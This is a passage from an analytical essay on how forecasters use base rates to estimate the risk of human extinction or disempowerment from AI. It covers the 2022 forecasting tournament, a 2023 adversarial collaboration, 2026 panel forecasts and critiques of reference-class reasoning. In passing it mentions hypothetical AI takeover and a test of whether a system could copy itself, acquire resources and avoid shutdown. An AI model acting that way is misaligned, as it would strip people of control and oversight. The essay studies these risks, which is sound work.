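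The choice of denominator within the species class has a much larger effect. If the 50% loss of megafauna species after human arrival were the only species estimate, the pooled figure would be about 27%. If the 0.11% for an average primate were the only one, it would be about 0.25%. The first figure is more than 100 times the second, a difference about as large as the effect of the averaging rule. Two people could therefore agree on every class weight and still reach very different results, because one treats humans as the relevant kind of newcomer and the other treats them as one primate among 450.

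The pooled figure also depends on timing. It falls to about 0.2% if AI changes the world at the pace of a biological species, and rises to about 4.9% if the amount of computation sets the pace. Freitas-Groff's 6.7% for species is a compromise between these assumptions. To choose between them, forecasters need evidence about how quickly AI systems can act in the physical world.

### How many figures are close to certainty

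Probability estimates from past cases seem to range from nearly zero to nearly one. If the outcome is extinction, most of the high estimates no longer apply, but the low ones still do, since several known threats have a probability of causing extinction far below one in a million.

The 83% and 91% from colonial history are rates of lost independence, not extinction. The near-total dependence of surviving large animals on human decisions isn't extinction either, and the critical AI incident given a 99% chance could happen without anyone dying. The 99% for industrialization is for extinction, but it is an upper limit from a single case.

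In Freitas-Groff's collection, the highest figure for extinction is the 67% of megafauna genera that disappeared after humans arrived. The product class has a figure of 58.5%, but that is the share of car models recalled. Freitas-Groff concludes that megafauna are the only class that supports an extinction probability in the middle or high double digits. The class averages run from 0.005% to 6.7%, a very wide range but all well below an even chance.

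Someone who wants a figure above 67% can find one by narrowing the class. Freitas-Groff puts megafauna losses at 62% to 80% in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. The count for Australia's largest land animals is higher, at nearly 90%, and the handful of other human species could give a figure as high as 100%.

Freitas-Groff compares the difference between continents to the worry that AI might become powerful too quickly for people to adapt. That comparison would justify the higher rates only for a forecaster who already expects powerful AI to arrive suddenly. Someone who expects people and AI to develop alongside each other for decades could use the same argument to choose 11% to 26%. A forecaster who picks Australia only because it had the worst losses is choosing the class by its outcome.

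Near-certain probabilities are easier to defend for disempowerment. None of the roughly 81 threatening inventions permanently took control away from humanity, so the Jeffreys formula gives 0.6% for this outcome as well. Colonial history gives up to 91%, about 150 times as much. But most of the colonized countries later regained independence, and the rate for lasting losses of control is closer to 25%.

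## How forecasters have used base rates for AI risk

The largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for it. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks that study existential risk. The forecasts are now dated, but the organizers encouraged participants to explain them in writing, and those explanations offer some evidence of whether good forecasters start from base rates when the subject is AI.

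### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022 and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. The organizers later grouped them into teams, which debated the questions, revised their forecasts and summarized the main arguments. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

An event counted as an AI catastrophe if AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as AI extinction if AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians below come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

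| Median forecast in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters also estimated the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids. Their medians were 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. Each works out to an average risk of about 0.5 in a million a year. Multiplying a base rate by the length of each period would produce this pattern. The rate is close to the 0.6 in a million a year that Freitas-Groff derives from the survival of *Homo erectus*.

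If the yearly risk were constant, extinction would be about ten times as likely by 2100 as by 2030, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI rises 3,800-fold. They evidently expected nearly all of the danger to come from systems that did not exist yet. Their forecast of 0.38% by 2100, though low, is almost 90 times their forecast for extinction from natural causes.

The superforecasters also thought an AI catastrophe was unusually likely to lead to extinction. They gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, nearly twice that of an AI catastrophe, but gave nuclear extinction only a 0.074% chance. Dividing the medians suggests that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. The comparison is rough because the median forecaster may differ between questions. Still, a reference class of wars and epidemics would not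 support a ratio as high as 1 in 6.

### Scoring a forecast for 2100

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for this subject. For questions about years after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted these answers best got the highest scores. Someone who believed the risk of AI extinction was 10% could still score well by predicting the two groups' medians of 0.38% and 3%.

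People who scored well tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, says there is some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make more accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may know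 how their colleagues think.

Reciprocal scoring also can't identify the right reference class. If one participant had found a much better historical comparison for AI that nobody else used, it would not have helped that participant predict the others' answers.

### Which past cases the teams cited

Hadshar's account quotes the written arguments of nine teams, and in these quotations only one team bases a low forecast on a base rate. Some of its members thought extinction was very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate" because killing nearly everyone is difficult. They made the same argument about killing 10% of humanity.

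It is unclear from the quoted passages which base rate the forecasters meant, and this matters a great deal for the 10% threshold. If they meant catastrophes caused by AI, there were none on record. If they meant catastrophes from any cause, Steinhardt's figure of 0.2% a year would have given about 14.5% by 2100, nearly seven times the superforecasters' median for AI.

Another team warned that people tend to underestimate humanity's defences in uncertain scenarios "without a base rate", which implies that AI risk doesn't have one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly objects that estimates based on past observations are unreliable for AI risk because there is no reference class.

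Hadshar chose the quotations to illustrate arguments, so they don't show how often teams used base rates in their full write-ups. In the quotations, three teams appealed to a different kind of history, past predictions about AI. They argued that people had repeatedly expected too much of AI, and one cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bold claims. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled in a passage quoted in a comment on Hadshar's post that many others suspected the latest progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

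Two other teams used the record of predictions to argue the opposite. One noted that progress on specific tasks had often been faster than experts predicted. The other cited a forecasting contest in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety. Both sides could be right about their own examples, because predictions of human-level AI had often been too early, while recent predictions of test scores had often been too low. The choice between these records affects when a forecaster expects powerful AI to arrive, but neither contains much information about what that AI would do afterwards.

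One team compared humanity with raccoons rather than with the megafauna. It argued that an AI system attacking humanity would have no reason to hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, just as humans would have no reason to exterminate the world's raccoons. Raccoons survived the arrival of humans, but mammoths are an equally fair comparison and did not, so a forecaster needs the extinction rate across many species.

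Without an agreed base rate, forecasters may start from other people's estimates. Another commenter on Hadshar's post points out that the background material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. This could have moved participants' estimates towards 5%. Such effects can be large. In a parallel survey of the public, the median extinction estimate was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the organizers presented the question. Tournament participants were presumably harder to sway, since many of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities.

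How the organizers recruited experts may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts' 3% may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

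### How much depended on whether AGI would arrive

Forecasters may give a low probability of extinction from AI because they think advanced AI is safe, or because they think it is unlikely to arrive before the forecast's end date. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world to a similar degree.

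| Median chance of AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row are lower than in the main results because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts who answered this later survey.

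If the median superforecaster were one person with consistent beliefs, a 0.225% total risk of extinction and a 1% risk given AGI by 2070 would imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. Any higher chance would push the total risk above 0.225%. The same calculation for the experts gives a chance of at most one in three. These limits are rough, because medians needn't combine like one person's beliefs and the later survey defined extinction less precisely.

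Doubts about AGI therefore explain much of the superforecasters' low figure but less of their disagreement with the experts. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without assuming AGI and still six times theirs when assuming it. Extending the deadline to 2200 narrowed the gap much more, to just over a factor of two.

### Slow change or the arrival of a new species

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants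 were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The definition excludes futures in which billions of people live under AI control.

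| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the gap, and some of the change was unrelated to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, which lowered their forecast of catastrophe but didn't make their overall outlook much better.

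One concerned participant did lower a forecast after better understanding how often other species died out once humans arose, and gave that as the reason. The rate is high for the largest animals and low for small ones. This is only one case, but it suggests that looking closely at a reference class can change the mind of someone who already relies on it.

The two groups also differed in their broader assumptions about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

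These starting points are less contradictory than they look, because species also disappeared slowly. Steinhardt puts the loss of mammal species at about 34% over the 40,000 years or so in which humans spread across the world. If those losses had been spread evenly, each species would have had about a 0.08% chance of dying out in any 77-year period, the time from 2023 to 2100, which is close to the skeptics' 0.12%. Applying the whole 34% to the arrival of AI, regardless of how long the losses took, gives a figure above the concerned group's 20%. Nobody in the project is known to have made this calculation, and the close match with the skeptics' figure is probably a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that two people could accept the same extinction record and disagree by a factor of several hundred about the risk this century, just because they expect AI to act at different speeds.

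Participants also argued about whether to use base rates at all. One concerned participant thought base rates would help little if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. Another said that "different reference classes point to different priors", which should make people doubt any extremely confident starting point. That objection applies equally to starting points of 0.0001% and 99%. One skeptic, asked for the concerned side's best arguments, wrote that the skeptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates".

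Some arguments for lower risk used a reference class of arguments instead of events. A concerned participant, summarizing the skeptics' case, said that long chains of reasoning without direct evidence are often wrong. One skeptic cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, as a doom scenario that had little to do with what happened. Nobody gave a failure rate for such arguments, and a list of famous false alarms would leave out the warnings that people acted on in time. Y2K may be one of those warnings, since many programmers spent years fixing the problem.

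A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it had to explain why AI would break with precedent, while skeptics could just point out that nothing similar had happened before. This seems partly right, but the concerned group had a precedent too. Its members needed long arguments mainly to explain why humans would be in the position of the mammoths.

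Some of the disagreement was about whether anyone would survive. The groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That is still a 32-fold gap, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't explain most of it.

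The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might settle the dispute. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, although each expected such demonstrations to change their estimate of the risk only slightly on average.

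Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the similar lack of movement in the 2022 tournament may have occurred because participants were looking for confirmation, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, rather than carefully updating on evidence. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

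### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The disagreement was much smaller when the 2023 participants considered a much longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of three very bad outcomes within a thousand years: extinction, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

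The skeptics were therefore not confident that humans would be safe from AI. If their 30% reflected a constant yearly risk over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%. This is more than 20 times their forecast for existential catastrophe, but it also covers outcomes that leave billions of people alive. Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the period and the outcomes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the agreement.

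Another question in the survey asked when AI would have replaced humans as the main force determining the future, with an advantage over people at least as large as the one people had over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people on more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The skeptics evidently expected AI to become better than people at most mental work centuries before it became more powerful than people.

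The skeptics could accept that humans would eventually be in a position like that of gorillas and still give a very low probability of extinction by 2100. A forecaster who rejects the species comparison altogether would not have that reason to expect the risk to keep growing for centuries.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

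| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave 24.6%. Past disappointments with AI predicted the next three years poorly. The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold, for example, was 2035, ten years too late.

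Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were nearly identical in accuracy. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, especially the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 60 times as much in 2024 as they actually did. A forecaster who always assumed that new technology would arrive more slowly than specialists expect would have done well on hydrogen but badly on AI.

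Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

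This favours starting from history, but it helps little with extinction. Extending a trend requires past values, and for human extinction those are all zero. The no-change rule would have correctly predicted no AI-caused extinction in each year so far, but it would predict the same for a year in which the danger was real.

The AI results weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low estimates, their doubt that AGI would arrive soon. A forecaster who gave a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrived would put the extinction risk at about 0.2%. Raising only the chance of AGI, to 80%, would raise that risk to 0.8%, still less than half of the experts' 2%. We can't tell from test scores whether the 1% estimate was too low.

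The Institute also found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their views about long-term risk. This record therefore gives little reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, or the reverse. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and critics doubt that anyone can measure skill at forecasting extinction.

Not all forecasters with good records give low numbers. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, and Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, had higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. In 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, if no other catastrophe came first. A takeover could leave many survivors, so this figure isn't comparable with the tournament's 0.38%. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast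 that is closer in definition, a 1.9% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's most recent estimates of catastrophic risk date from May and June 2026 and use the same threshold as the tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median estimates for two scenarios, one in which progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and one in which progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

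| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who considered the two scenarios equally likely and ignored anything in between would estimate 6% by 2100. The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because it is based on a panel of different people that includes economists and policy researchers.

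Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Deadly failures of infrastructure and transport are common enough to provide ordinary base rates, though we can't tell from the panel's answers how many people used them.

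Superforecasters' expectations about AGI have also changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2047 if that happened. Together these figures suggest about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas the superforecasters' answers in 2022 implied at most a 22.5% chance by 2070. Some of the increase may come from the change in wording, because the 2026 definition covers only non-physical work and is therefore easier to meet.

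The panel may still be underestimating AI. In April and May 2026, its median forecasts were that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

One of the panel's questions comes close to asking people how much weight they give each reference class. It uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The average expert gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters' answers were almost the same, with 8.5% for level 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters'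 average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase.

Someone could combine these weights with the base rates for each class. If an AI comparable to the rise of humans had a 50% chance of causing human extinction, matching the share of megafauna species that were lost, the experts' 11% would contribute 5.5 percentage points of risk and the superforecasters' 8.5% would contribute about 4. This isn't what the panel members believe, because the scale ranks the size of an effect and not whether it is harmful, and the rise of humans was very good for humans. Still, even a modest weight on the species comparison can produce an estimate many times higher than the tournament's 0.38%.

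Other recent studies use definitions or respondents that make comparison difficult. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10%. But the survey set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so the Institute's threshold is roughly 800 times higher.

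In 2026, Kauk gave 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they estimated the probability at about 10%. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating material from their training data, including published expert surveys, so the result adds little independent evidence.

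### A forecaster who published the base rate

Unusually, Steinhardt's essay includes the historical record behind its numbers, so readers can compare that record with other people's forecasts. At the historical rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity between 2022 and 2100 is about 14.5%. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a lower figure, 9%, for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, and the median expert gave a higher one, 20%. The comparison is inexact because Steinhardt counts events that last up to a decade, while the tournament allowed only five years.

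The panel's 2026 forecasts imply less risk from causes other than AI than the historical rate does. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, close to the 14% or so that Steinhardt's rate gives for the same period. But the typical expert attributed two-thirds of the total to AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else, around a third of what history would suggest. If progress is slow, the forecast for AI was 2%, and the typical expert attributed about 30% of the risk to AI. Together these imply a total of roughly 7%, half the historical rate.

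The experts may have counted some familiar dangers as AI risks, such as a war or an epidemic that AI helped to start. Some panel members argued that AI is becoming involved in every path to catastrophe. Such counting is a less convincing explanation for the low total under slow progress, where AI accounts for much less of the risk.

Forecasters may also think the world has become safer. Steinhardt sees a calm period beginning in the 1950s. Better food production and the absence of major wars could explain it, though he worries that the peace may not last. None of his 17 worst catastrophes began after 1945. A forecaster could therefore count only the years since 1950 and use a much lower rate than one who starts in 1500. But if the rate since 1500, about 2% a year, still held, there would be about a one-in-five chance of going 76 years without such an event, so the calm is only weak evidence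 that the danger has fallen.

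## Whether the spread leaves base rates any force

Depending on which past cases they count, forecasters can get an extinction probability of almost zero or of more than one half. Freitas-Groff still considers base rates useful here, and disagrees that people should set them aside and argue about AI directly. Different ways of combining the reference classes give a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff takes this to mean that concern about AI isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses a minuscule chance of an enormous loss to justify almost any demand.

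Freitas-Groff adds that even if people can't agree on a reference class, they can see which one an estimate depends on. Someone who puts the risk at 30% must be relying heavily on the comparison with species displaced by humans, or on arguments specific to AI, while someone who says 0.01% must think that comparison is almost irrelevant. Either person can then explain why, which is more useful than exchanging percentages.

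A forecaster with strong evidence about AI itself could reasonably end up well outside the range. Freitas-Groff chose the reference classes, and recommends adjusting the result for other arguments by asking how much more likely each one makes a disaster.

### How class weights turn into an estimate

The forecast depends heavily on how much weight each reference class gets. Suppose, as a simplification, that past technologies imply a 1% chance of extinction and displaced species imply 50%. A forecaster who gives species a weight of 0.1 and technologies 0.9 gets 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. With equal weights, the answer is 25.5%.

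New evidence, however dramatic, changes the weights and the estimate only if it is more likely under one comparison than the other. The forecaster who gave the species comparison a weight of 0.1 started with odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is twice as likely if that comparison is right doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which raises the weight to 0.18 and the estimate to 9.9%.

| Starting weight on species | Starting estimate | After evidence twice as likely under species | After evidence 100 times as likely under species |
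|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 9.9% | 46.0% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 33.7% | 49.5% |

Two forecasters who start far apart will end up close together if the evidence is strong enough and they agree on how to read it, but weak evidence will leave most of the gap. The evidence would have to be nine times as likely under the species comparison to raise the first forecaster to the second's starting point of 25.5%.

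In this example, the base rates keep the estimate between 1% and 50%, but within that range it depends almost entirely on the weights. Halving the technology figure from 1% to 0.5% lowers the estimate only from 5.9% to about 5.5%, whereas moving another 0.1 of weight from technology to species raises it to 10.8%. Forecasters would probably improve the estimate more by working out which class AI belongs to than by refining the rate for each class.

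Even the limits hold only if one of the two comparisons is right. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI resembles neither, history provides no estimate of the risk in that case. The overall estimate could then vary by up to 20 percentage points, depending on the forecaster's other beliefs about AI.

### Reference class tennis

When people disagree about how to weight reference classes, the argument often turns into reference class tennis, in which neither side can show that its comparison is better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes such an exchange in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), about whether AI would rapidly improve itself and transform the world. A blogger called taw grouped this idea with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly been false. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with four earlier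 jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two.

Yudkowsky offered a third class, which contained the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look far too cautious. He complained that any of the three classes would look obvious afterwards. If growth accelerated across the whole economy, people would say it had been like farming all along, and if nothing happened, they would say it had been like the failed prophecies.

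Yudkowsky still accepts base rates in cases like that of the Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before. Their earlier essays resembled the new one as closely as they resembled each other, so their record was an excellent guide to when they would finish. The comparisons for AI don't meet that standard, because mammoths and ground sloths had much more in common with each other than either has with a civilization that is itself building the newcomer.

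Yudkowsky also complains that people use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. They pick a class, announce that the outside view is more reliable, and treat any further detail about AI as an excuse. Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, since he had already spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and thinks the real issue is how well people have tested the concepts they use. "Self-improving" is a concept without much of a track record, unlike farming and economic growth, which are familiar and measurable.

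Yudkowsky would rather use causal reasoning than reference classes, and make weak, vague predictions. That avoids disputes over which reference class to use, but people who reason causally about AI also disagree enormously, and nobody has shown that this method predicts the effects of new technologies well. Questions in ordinary forecasting tournaments also belong to many reference classes, and good forecasters still choose useful ones, but they get regular feedback on their choices, and nobody forecasting human extinction can.

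Kokotajlo made a related complaint in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). By then, people were using “outside view” to mean trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other methods were getting undeserved credit from the success of reference classes in forecasting research.

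Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, not to stop using reference classes. He reserves the term "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calls looser comparisons analogies. A reviewer objected below his post that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that asking them what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

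By Kokotajlo's standard, the three conquests in Kokotajlo's own earlier post are an analogy, and so is the comparison with megafauna. This seems right. An analogy can show that an outcome is possible and suggest how it might happen, but a rate that is precise for megafauna, such as 50% of species, is only a rough suggestion about AI.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object more strongly in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't mind if researchers or companies forecast extinction risk. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that no existing estimate provides one. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would certainly burden some people in order to prevent a speculative harm.

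They consider three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past cases, calculating from a trusted theory, and citing the forecaster's good track record. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss, and an insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. Past cases are a weaker guide to political events, and a much weaker one to extinction from AI. They write that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

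Theory can't fill the gap as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and there is no comparable theory of either.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers are still making judgments about the risk. Someone who calls it "negligible" has also made an estimate, but readers can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks, but it is fair to ask which range. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a point about communication, since numbers also need interpretation. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented her 15% chance of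 doom as an optimistic view.

Another reply is that forecasts can be useful even when the reference class is poor. Few past events closely resembled Russia's threat to Ukraine in late 2021, and newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the probability of an invasion was 34% in mid-December and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion began. Readers could learn more from this rise than from a single estimate. But forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and had seen other invasions, so the example supports forecasting under uncertainty more than it supports any particular probability of extinction.

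Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive when they criticize single figures presented without reasons. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' explanations, and say that forecasts should come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them. A published set of base rates and weights meets at least that standard, and it lets a critic find the step that makes a number high or low, such as the division by 450 primates.

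### Could a track record expose inflated estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers can't rely on a forecaster's track record in place of a direct justification when the event is rare, because a forecaster could exaggerate small risks for a lifetime without it showing in their scores. They illustrate this with two forecasters who somehow know the true probability of every event. One always reports that probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower.

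They calculate how many forecasts each person would have to make for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better average score. Each would need roughly a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

The numbers are so large because the forecasters rarely differ. The calculation assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred has a probability below 1%. On those questions the accurate forecaster gains an average of about 0.0025 points, or 0.000025 points per question overall. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about half a point, which is 20,000 times the overall average gain. Including the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out raises the figure from a hundred million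 to about two billion.

However, they also assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, as people in a tournament normally do, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out, so about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. The forecaster who never goes below 1% would expect about 11 of those events to happen, but only five or six would.

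Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probabilities are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. So the calculation shows that ordinary tournaments, which have few questions about very rare events, are bad at detecting this bias. It doesn't support the essay's conclusion that the bias is "simply empirically undetectable".

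Narayanan and Kapoor separately raise a harder problem, which a forecasting tournament on rare events would not solve. A forecaster who is well calibrated on coups and dam failures might not be well calibrated on human extinction. To trust the forecaster's record, a policymaker would have to assume that the skill carries over, which is another judgment about which cases are similar.

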